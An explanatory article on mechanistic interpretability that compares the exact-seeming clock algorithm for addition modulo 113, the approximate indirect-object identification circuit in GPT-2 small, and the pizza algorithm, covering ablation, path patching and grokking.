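# Modular addition and indirect-object identification: an exact and an approximate circuit compared

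## Two tasks, two networks and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers and connections inside it. Training sets those numbers automatically, so a network's builders know what they trained it to do but usually have little idea how it does it. Two of the best-known attempts concern a small network that adds numbers and a language model that completes a certain kind of sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists both among the studies that extended this work to language models and small arithmetic networks.

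Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. This is addition modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The input is three symbols, the two numbers and an equals sign, and the output is a guess at the sum. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and 30% of them were used for training. The network soon memorised those but kept failing on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues examined the network's internal computations and found a trigonometric formula that adds angles on a circle.

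In the sentence task, a model continues text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most readers would supply "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this task, which they call indirect-object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It learned the pattern from general text, without being trained specifically on this task. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with places, objects and names from a list of 100. The templates already yield tens of millions of sentences, and English has many more with the same structure. A model can get the answer by finding the names, discarding any that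 occurs twice and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues attribute this procedure in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads and assign a role to each.

| | Addition network | GPT-2 small on the sentence task |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One layer, 4 attention heads, 512 neurons | 12 layers of 12 attention heads, with neurons in every layer |
| Possible inputs | 12,769 | An open-ended set of sentences |
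| Training | This one task | General text |
| Source of the right answer | A known mathematical function | A regularity of English |
| Performance | Nearly 100% on unseen pairs | Prefers the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time |

### The parts of a transformer

Both networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In the addition network the list has 128 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a way of picturing what follows, and most later work on circuits uses it. Each position in the text has a running total, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every later part reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At the end of the network the stream is therefore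 a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It has two separable jobs, selecting which positions to read from and determining what to copy from them. For instance, at the last word of the Mary and John sentence, a head can read from the position of "Mary" and copy the name to the current position. The addition network cannot work without this movement of information, because the two numbers are at separate positions and the network must produce the answer at the equals sign.

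An MLP is the layer of neurons that follows attention. It processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it (in the addition network, negative values become zero), which lets the layer compute what weighted sums alone cannot.

The last step, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits, which are scores for each possible output. There are 113 possible outputs in the addition network and about 50,000 in GPT-2 small. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, which is why Wang and colleagues measure the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averages 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. In a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

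Since the final stream is a sum, each part's contribution to a given logit can be calculated directly in the addition network. GPT-2 small rescales the stream just before the unembedding, which makes its logits slightly harder to split into contributions. Wang and colleagues note that their measurements of what single heads write towards a name do not properly account for this rescaling.

### Circuits and the tests for them

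One can draw a network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that is hypothesised to produce a given behaviour. The obvious way to test the hypothesis is to run the circuit without the rest of the network, which requires deciding what the other components should output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that the circuit computes a definite function, which one can compare with the whole network, only once those outputs are fixed.

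Replacing a part's output in this way is called ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement.

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero. When Nanda and colleagues did this to the attention heads of the addition network, its loss (the penalty that training drives down) rose from almost nothing to 24.3. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would score about 4.7.
- **Mean ablation** substitutes an average. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. This wipes out which name the head was carrying and keeps the fact that it was carrying a name.
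- **Resample ablation** substitutes the output the same part produces on another input. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give an example: run a model on "The capital of Germany is", but paste in one component's output from "The capital of France is". If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information about the country.

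Papers differ in how they use "resample". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses it only for a replacement input drawn at random and has a separate name for a matched one, as with France and Germany, while *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) does not distinguish the two.

Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of a network may rely on the usual level of an earlier part's output, so setting that output to zero can do more than remove the information it carried. The choice made little difference in the addition network. When Nanda and colleagues removed the shortcut that lets the stream bypass the MLP, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the mean, and accuracy did not change. The choice matters more for circuits in language models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness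 Metrics are not Robust* lists six decisions in any such test, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate nodes or edges, and argues that published evaluations are sensitive to all of them.

An ordinary ablation changes what a part sends to everything downstream of it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what the part sends along chosen paths. For example, to test whether a late head writes directly to the output, they replaced what it sends along the direct path with what it sends when the sentence has three unrelated names, and held all the other heads at their original values. If the logit difference drops, the head's output was directly raising the correct name's logit relative to the other name's. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of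 paths through a network.

All of these methods locate a behaviour but, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, locating it is separate from explaining what the located parts compute. That explanation requires a formula or a procedure, and a measure of how well it fits. The usual measure for formulas is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the formula's squared errors to the quantity's squared deviations from its own mean. Suppose a quantity takes the values 0 and 10 and a formula gives 1 and 9. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared deviations to 50, so the formula explains 96% of the variance. The formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the addition network's logits explains 95%. This percentage doesn't show whether the remaining error is spread over all the inputs or concentrated on a few.

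The phrase "the circuit" can also mislead, because a circuit that passes its tests may be one of several that would have passed. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran an automated circuit search on five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The search returned differently wired circuits for common and rare tokens, and also when it was repeated on tokens of the same frequency. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

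How specific a circuit is to its task can also depend on the size of its pieces. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including the sentence task, from five more recent models. When the pieces were whole heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared from one example to the next. These results show that a circuit found for a task may not be specific to it. They do not carry over directly to the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, because Wang and colleagues worked with whole heads and chose and interpreted them by hand.

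### Three things "exact" can mean

People often call the addition result exact and the sentence result approximate. This is partly right, but "exact" can refer to at least three properties.

A network gives *exact answers* if it produces the right output on every input in its domain. An explanation of the network is an *exact description* if the formula it states matches the numbers the network computes, and it has *full coverage* if it includes every part of the network that contributes to the behaviour.

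A toy network shows how much these can differ. Its input x is a whole number from 0 to 9, and its task is to determine whether x is at least 5. The network has two parts, A and B, which do the same job. Each computes a score, and the network outputs the larger one. A positive score means yes.

Suppose first that both parts compute roughly x − 4.5, with irregular deviations of up to 0.3. Every answer is right because the deviations are too small to flip a sign. Now suppose somebody explains the network as "A computes x − 4.5". This explanation omits B and only approximates what A computes, so only the network's answers are exact.

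If both parts are changed to compute exactly x − 5.5, the network gets 5 wrong. The explanation "A computes x − 5.5, and that is the output" matches every output exactly, including the mistake. But it still omits B, so anyone who relied on it would expect the network to fail without A, when B would still supply the same scores.

In the final case, the irregular deviations around x − 5.5 return, and the explanation names both parts and the rule that the larger score wins. The explanation covers everything, but the network still gets 5 wrong, and the formula no longer matches the network's numbers.

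The duplicate part reflects a practical concern, because GPT-2 small contains heads that take over when others are removed. Wang and colleagues use much the same example, two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR, to show why a circuit that performs well by itself can still be incomplete.

The three properties are also harder to check for the sentence task than for the addition network. Anyone can run the addition network on all 12,769 questions and compare its answers with arithmetic. The sentence task has no complete list of questions, and it is unclear what counts as a wrong answer. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of 49% on average, and part of the remainder goes to other continuations that are good English (John might have given a drink to a friend). An answer therefore counts as right under a weaker standard, if the correct name outscores the repeated one. The description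 of the sentence task is also less exact. The addition formula predicts logits, up to a scale for each wave that is fitted to the network, while the recipe about discarding repeated names predicts only a name and doesn't explain why the logit difference should be 3.56 rather than 2 or 10. Coverage is easier to check in the addition network because its 4 heads and 512 neurons can be examined individually, whereas Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left the MLPs for later work.

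Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the strictest standard, that explanation and network agree on every input, too demanding for modern networks. To meet it, they had to restrict the inputs severely or include nearly every part of the network, so they used the average disagreement instead. They hope that even quite incomplete explanations will be useful, for instance in finding inputs on which a model fails. For someone worried about rare failures, though, they suggest using the largest disagreement, because a small average can hide a large error on a few inputs. An explanation good enough for one purpose may therefore be useless for the other, so for each circuit we ask in which of the three senses it falls short and whether that matters for the intended use.

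## The clock algorithm for addition modulo 113

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The hour hand starts at 300 degrees and moves 90 degrees, and 390 degrees is the same position as 30, so you can read the answer off the clock face without subtracting 12. Nanda and colleagues found that their addition network works in much the same way, on dials with 113 marks. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) renamed it the clock algorithm to distinguish it from a method they found in similar networks, which averages two points on the dial instead of adding their angles.

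### From numbers to angles and back

A network can store an angle as two ordinary numbers, its cosine and its sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle. For a number n the angle is wn, where

w = 2πk/113

and 2π is one full turn in radians. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the hand goes round as n runs through all 113 values. Whatever k is, adding 113 to n adds exactly k full turns and brings the hand back to the same point. The "modulo 113" part of the task therefore needs no step of its own. At frequency 14, moving from one number to the next turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, about 44.6 degrees.

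The algorithm has four steps.

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the two inputs a and b.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the angle-addition identities of school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Score every candidate answer c from 0 to 112 with a third identity:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
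4. Do this at several frequencies and add up the scores.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b modulo 113 gets the highest score in step 3.

At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2 degrees (coordinates −0.768 and 0.640) and 50 is at 70.1 degrees (coordinates 0.341 and 0.940). To compute 100 + 50, the identities in step 2 combine these coordinates into −0.864 and −0.504, which is the point at 210.3 degrees. The number 37 is at that point, so it scores 1.

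Steps 1, 3 and 4 are easy for a network. Step 1 is a lookup, because training can put any function of a number into that number's embedding. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for any given c, so each score is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2. A single matrix can produce all 113 scores and also do the addition in step 4. Step 2 is hard because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, which weighted sums cannot do.

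### Where the network multiplies

An attention head can multiply because its output depends on how much it attends to a position times what it copies from there. In the addition network all four heads act at the equals sign. On average they give the equals sign itself at most 0.4% of their attention and divide the rest between a and b. If a head gives a share A to the first number, it gives 1 − A to the second, and its output is

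A·v(a) + (1−A)·v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (A − ½)(v(a) − v(b)),

where v(n) is what the head copies from the number n. The last term is a product of two varying quantities, as step 2 requires.

Nanda and colleagues found that A − ½ is itself very nearly a wave. In each head it is close to α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) plus a similar term in sines, for some constant α, and this form explains 98 to 99% of its variance. To see what follows, ignore the term in sines and suppose that the head copies sin(wn). The product is then

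α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

which multiplies out to

α(cos(wa)sin(wa) + cos(wb)sin(wb)) − α(sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)).

The second bracket is exactly sin(w(a+b)). The first bracket contains terms that depend on only one input, which must cancel or drop out later.

Two of the four heads do this, head 0 at frequency 35 and head 2 at frequency 52. The attention of heads 1 and 3 also follows a wave, at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so when head 1 attends more to a, head 3 attends more to b by the same amount. Both copy nearly the same content, which includes all five key frequencies. When their outputs are added, the products cancel and v(a) + v(b) remains, so the two heads together only amplify waves that the embedding already supplies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay, a pressure during training towards small weights, favours keeping the embedding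 small and boosting the waves afterwards.

The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must then come from the MLP. Its neurons don't multiply inputs directly, but they apply a nonlinear function to a sum, which can produce products of the terms. Squaring is the clearest example, because (x + y)² contains 2xy. The neurons here use a cruder nonlinear function, which sets negative values to zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the exact function matters in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a two-layer network without attention to add modulo 23, then replaced the function its neurons apply. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring but fell to 4%, about the level of guessing, with a linear function, which produces no products.

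In the network for addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with a second-degree polynomial, a weighted sum of the waves in a and b at one frequency and of products of two such waves. The fit explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, though researchers later disputed whether neurons really compute second-degree terms. The fitted neurons fall into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. The network therefore runs five largely separate computations, one for each frequency, until their contributions to the logits are added.

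### Why one dial is not enough

In principle, a single frequency always gives the right answer, since only the correct c scores 1, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, eight steps turn the hand by 112/113 of a circle, so an answer that is off by 8 lands right next to the correct one and scores 0.998.

Choosing another frequency does not help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the 113 numbers on the same 113 evenly spaced points in a different order, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one, with a score of 0.998. Which wrong answer is next to it depends on the frequency, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones. With equal weights, the scores are as follows.

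| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| Off by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

An answer off by 8 does almost perfectly at frequency 14 and almost as badly as possible at frequency 35. The strongest rival overall is off by 16, and it still trails by 2.41. One wave with five times the strength would lead its runner-up by only 0.008, about 300 times less. (The network's real waves differ in strength, so its own gaps are not exactly these.)

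Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so a network with one frequency would need far larger weights to be as confident as one with several, and weight decay penalises large weights. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation for a 24-neuron network that adds modulo 67. That network used frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26, which reinforce one another at the right answer and so lower the loss without larger weights.

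### How closely the network follows the formula

Nanda and colleagues checked the formula at each stage from the embedding to the output. Any list of 113 values, one per number, can be written as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, and for an arbitrary list all 56 would contribute. In the network's embedding, only six have appreciable size, and later layers make significant use of five of those. A similar pattern appears in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), where five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy (the sum of squared sizes) in a transformer trained to add modulo 97. In networks without attention, the share was about 75%.

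The formula fits the network most closely at the readout. Multiplying the MLP's output weights by the unembedding gives one matrix that converts 512 neuron values into 113 logits. If the formula is right, this matrix should contain only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues subtracted those ten and found that the remainder's norm was less than 0.55% of the full matrix's norm, or about 0.003% when both norms are squared.

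Each of the ten patterns goes with a direction, a particular weighted sum of the neurons, and the formula predicts what the neurons should deliver along it. For the cosine at frequency 14 they deliver mainly

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The first identity in step 2 requires these two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. A single wave in a + b explains 93.2% of the variance along this direction and between 93.5% and 98.2% along each of the other nine. The formula for the logits explains 95% of the variance in about 1.44 million logits (113 for each question) using only five fitted coefficients, one per frequency.

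A good fit could still describe a pattern that the network never uses. To rule this out, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 fitted neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all Fourier components of the logits outside the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
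| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten readout directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

In the last row, the network without those ten directions has a higher loss than uniform guessing, which scores about 4.7. This is expected if what remains carries almost no information about the answer, because it still favours some answers over others, and confidence in a wrong answer raises the loss more than confidence in the right one lowers it. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. They found that each of the five key frequencies was necessary and that removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

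### Why the network improves when parts of it are removed

Four of the changes in the table lower the loss, and replacing the logits entirely with the formula lowers it most. This is because the loss here covers pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. For those pairs, most of the part of the logits that the formula doesn't capture seems to be noise. It raises some wrong answers and lowers others regardless of which answer is right, so removing it widens the gap between the right answer and the closest wrong ones.

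Some of this noise probably dates from early in training, when the network memorised its training pairs. Stored answers are useful for the stored pairs and arbitrary for all others. Another part comes from imperfect multiplication. Along the cosine direction for frequency 35, the neurons deliver 40.7 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). With equal coefficients this would be a pure wave in a + b. With these coefficients it works out as

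42.15 cos(w(a+b)) − 1.45 cos(w(a−b)),

and the difference between a and b has no bearing on their sum. Nanda and colleagues did not measure how much of the noise comes from each source.

Removing everything outside the key frequencies slightly increases the probability that the network gives to the right answer, from about 99.99998% (a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷) to about 99.99999%. This improvement complicates the claim that the algorithm is exact, because a formula that outperforms the network cannot describe it exactly. The network approximates the formula, and its answers are still right because its deviations are too small to close the gap between the right answer and the next most likely one.

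### What the formula leaves out

The account leaves 5% of the logit variance unexplained and omits 79 neurons that no single-frequency polynomial fits well. The test replaced only the other 433 neurons, so it does not show that these 79 have no effect. They may well contribute, but any contribution that matters must pass through the ten readout directions, because the network works with only those intact. The 85% cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since a neuron just above it counts as fitted with almost 15% of its variance unexplained.

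Nanda and colleagues also leave out the shortcut around the MLP. Removing the shortcut slightly hurts the network's performance, whereas removing the noise in the logits improves it. Because the formula omits this slightly useful part of the network, its coverage is not quite full.

The formula also does not predict which frequencies a network will use. Nanda et al. trained four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The key frequencies were 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first network; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss above chance level, and removing everything else lowered the loss. So the algorithm carries over from one network to the next, but its frequencies have to be measured in each network after training. He et al. partly explain where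 these frequencies come from. In their two-layer networks, every neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which compete as they grow. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be one that starts out large and whose input and output waves are already close to alignment. They proved this for neurons that square their input and start with small weights.

How well the formula fits also varies with the training set-up. Nanda and colleagues trained one network on 80% of all pairs, and it used just two frequencies, 38 and 41. It answers more than 99.95% of unseen questions correctly, yet the formula explains only 64% of the variance in its logits. This network is about as accurate as the main one, but the formula describes its computation much less well. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a formula has captured the computation. Deriving a guaranteed level of accuracy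 from the formula requires a proof, because a good fit is not enough.

### How training produces the circuit

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to trace how the circuit formed across checkpoints saved during training. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and a constant, are kept. It indicates how well the clock algorithm would do by itself. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. If the network has memorised those pairs, removing a few waves should hardly affect this loss.

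In the first phase, which lasts about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorises. Its loss on the training pairs and the excluded loss drop together, so the network is not yet using the key frequencies.

The second phase, circuit formation, runs to about pass 9,400. The loss stays low on training pairs and high on unseen ones, but the excluded loss climbs, which means that even the answers to the training pairs depend more and more on the waves. Meanwhile, the restricted loss begins to fall. The clock algorithm is therefore largely in place before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

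Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, later found progress that was even harder to see from the training loss. They trained one-layer transformers on the same task, addition modulo 113, but with a different rule for updating the weights. The networks got every training pair right at every checkpoint while their accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%, yet their training loss rose over the same period.

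Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps during the third phase, cleanup, which runs from about pass 9,400 to pass 14,000. Two mechanisms now produce the right answers for the training pairs, and weight decay favours whichever does so with smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this is the general algorithm because the weights it needs don't grow with the number of training pairs, whereas a memorising mechanism needs larger weights to store each additional pair. Below some size of training set, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general algorithm. They confirmed this by taking a network that had generalised and continuing its training on a much smaller set of pairs. The network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed.

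He and colleagues saw similar pruning inside single neurons. As one frequency in each neuron kept growing and weight decay removed the others, the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply. The total size of the weights was still rising at that point in their network, whereas it was falling steeply in the network of Nanda and colleagues. A drop in total weight is therefore not a reliable sign that cleanup is under way.

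Cleanup may also be incomplete, because the penalty for keeping the memorised part falls as that part shrinks. In a simplified model of the competition, Varma and colleagues showed that the best compromise can be a strong general mechanism alongside a weak memorising one, depending on how fast outputs grow with the weights. A weak memorising remnant would explain at least some of the noise that Nanda and colleagues removed from the trained network, improving its performance.

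## The pizza algorithm for the same task

The clock algorithm has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and in the network for addition modulo 113 the attention heads do part of that multiplying. Zhong and colleagues looked at what happens when attention cannot vary with the input. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model A gives both inputs the same fixed weight whatever the numbers are, so its heads can only add up what they read. Model B has ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Both models answer every held-out question correctly, and both place the numbers on circles. Model B uses the clock algorithm. Model A gets its answers by another route, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm because it works with points inside the circle instead of on its rim. (One sentence in their paper has the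 two models the wrong way round.)

### From a midpoint to an answer

On a clock face, the midpoint between the 1 and the 5 lies halfway from the centre to the 3. The midpoint between the 2 and the 4 lies in the same direction, further out. Both pairs add up to 6. The 8 and the 10 also add up to 6, because 18 is one full turn of 12 plus 6, but their midpoint lies on the opposite side, towards the 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line from the 3 to the 9. Pairs that add up to 7 have theirs on a line turned by 15 degrees, and every other answer has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

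For a circle of frequency k, with w = 2πk/59, the midpoint of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum of the inputs. The factor in front depends only on their difference and gives the midpoint's distance from the centre. The direction's angle is only half of the required w(a+b), and the same answer can appear on either side of the centre. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, because directions half a turn apart coincide once their angles are doubled.

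The clock algorithm would need a multiplication here. The pizza algorithm uses absolute values instead, which are easy for neurons that set negative inputs to zero: one neuron passes x when it is positive, another passes −x when that is positive, and their sum is |x|. Write t for w(a+b)/2. The absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates are |cos t| and |sin t|, each multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Subtracting the second from the first doubles the angle, thanks to the approximation

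|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The result is roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). The same subtraction with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The readout then works as in the clock algorithm and gives each candidate answer c the score

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

The pizza algorithm relies on an approximation, whereas the identities behind the clock algorithm are exact and any error comes from how the network carries them out. The two sides of |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t agree when t is a multiple of 45 degrees and differ by up to 0.17 in between, which is enough to produce a wrong answer. With 59 numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers are 6.1 degrees apart. If the correct angle is 18.3 degrees, three marks from the start, the two subtractions give a point at 15.2 degrees,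 which is slightly closer to the second mark than to the third. A network with a single circle and only these two subtractions would therefore get some sums wrong even if its weights were perfect. Trained networks add up many more neurons for each circle (44 for one circle in a network that Zhong and colleagues analysed), and the total follows the cosine more closely.

### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

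The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| multiplies every candidate's score by the same amount, so it shrinks the gaps between scores but never changes which candidate comes first. If the inputs are exactly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the factor is zero. On a 12-hour clock this happens for 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, which have different answers but the same midpoint. Because 59 is odd, no two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but at every frequency some pairs are within half a mark of opposite, where the factor is only 0.027.

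Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Their weak spots fall on different pairs, as the factors show.

| Difference between the inputs | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 0.949 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.027 | 0.133 |
| 26 | 0.027 | 0.530 | 0.339 |

For inputs that differ by 26, such as 40 and 14, the circle of frequency 17 contributes almost nothing, so the answer depends almost entirely on the other two circles. If all three circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 1.06 above the next-highest answer when the inputs are equal, but only 0.07 above it when they differ by 26.

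Zhong and colleagues tested what each circle does in the trained network by reducing the embedding to a few of its principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Each pair of components holds one circle. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of all sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as expected from the factor. With the first six components, which hold all three main circles, it reached 91.4%. Model B scored 100% with only its first six components, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, did a similar experiment on networks without attention. One circle could not do the task, two left a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero.

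Model A also has three weaker circles. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas, because each goes with one of the main circles and has twice its frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between any two numbers, so numbers on opposite sides of the main circle end up next to each other on the accompanying one. Inputs that differ by 26 are 177 degrees apart at frequency 17 and only 6 degrees apart at frequency 34. The midpoint on the accompanying circle already lies at the angle w(a+b), where w still belongs to the main circle, so this part of the computation needs no absolute values. It adds

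−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

to the score of c. For opposite inputs −cos(w(a−b)) is close to 1, and the accompanying circle supports the right answer just where the main circle is weakest. For equal inputs it is −1, so the accompanying circle then works against the right answer, but there the main circle is at its strongest. When Zhong and colleagues ran Model A with one accompanying circle at a time, this formula explained between 97.2% and 97.7% of the variance in the logits.

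Model A's dependence on these circles varies with what else is left in the embedding.

| What is left of Model A's embedding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One main circle | 32.8% |
| Three main circles (the first six components) | 91.4% |
| Everything except the accompanying circles | 99.7% |
| Three main and three accompanying circles | 100% |
| The accompanying circles without the main ones | 16.7% |

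Zhong and colleagues conclude that the accompanying circles play no significant part in the final network's predictions, since removing them lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, or about ten of the 3,481 sums. But when everything in the embedding outside the six circles is removed, accuracy is 100% with the accompanying circles and 91.4% without them. That small remainder of the embedding seems able to compensate for the loss of the accompanying circles. An explanation that listed only the three main circles would therefore pass the first test but still lack full coverage.

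The accompanying circles may have mattered more earlier in training. In a network with constant attention trained for 600 passes through the data, removing such a circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles form early to cover the weak spots and that weight decay later shrinks them.

Doubled frequencies had a much larger effect in the networks studied in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). These networks also add modulo 59 with constant attention, so they should use the pizza algorithm. Yet in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula only 86%. But for the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. In most neurons the second-strongest frequency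 was twice the strongest, and these doubled frequencies add the same kind of term as an accompanying circle. That term evens out the dependence on a − b until the total looks like the output of a clock. Yip and colleagues used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues (0.01 against 2), which may be why more of the doubled frequencies remained.

### Telling a pizza from a clock

Zhong and colleagues first isolated each of Model A's main circles and measured how well the pizza and clock formulas fitted all 59 × 59 × 59 logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for every circle and the clock formula about 75%.

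The clock formula would fit even a perfect pizza well, so its 75% fit to Model A doesn't show that Model A is partly a clock. Over all angles, |cos x| averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so the best multiple of the clock's score explains (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in a pizza's logits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found the same 81% both when they fitted the clock formula to artificial pizza logits and when they fitted the pizza formula to artificial clock logits. One formula's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the other's. The clock formula's 95% fit to the network for addition modulo 113 is higher than a pure pizza would give, but the 98% in Yip and colleagues' network shows that a pizza with strong doubled frequencies can reach that level.

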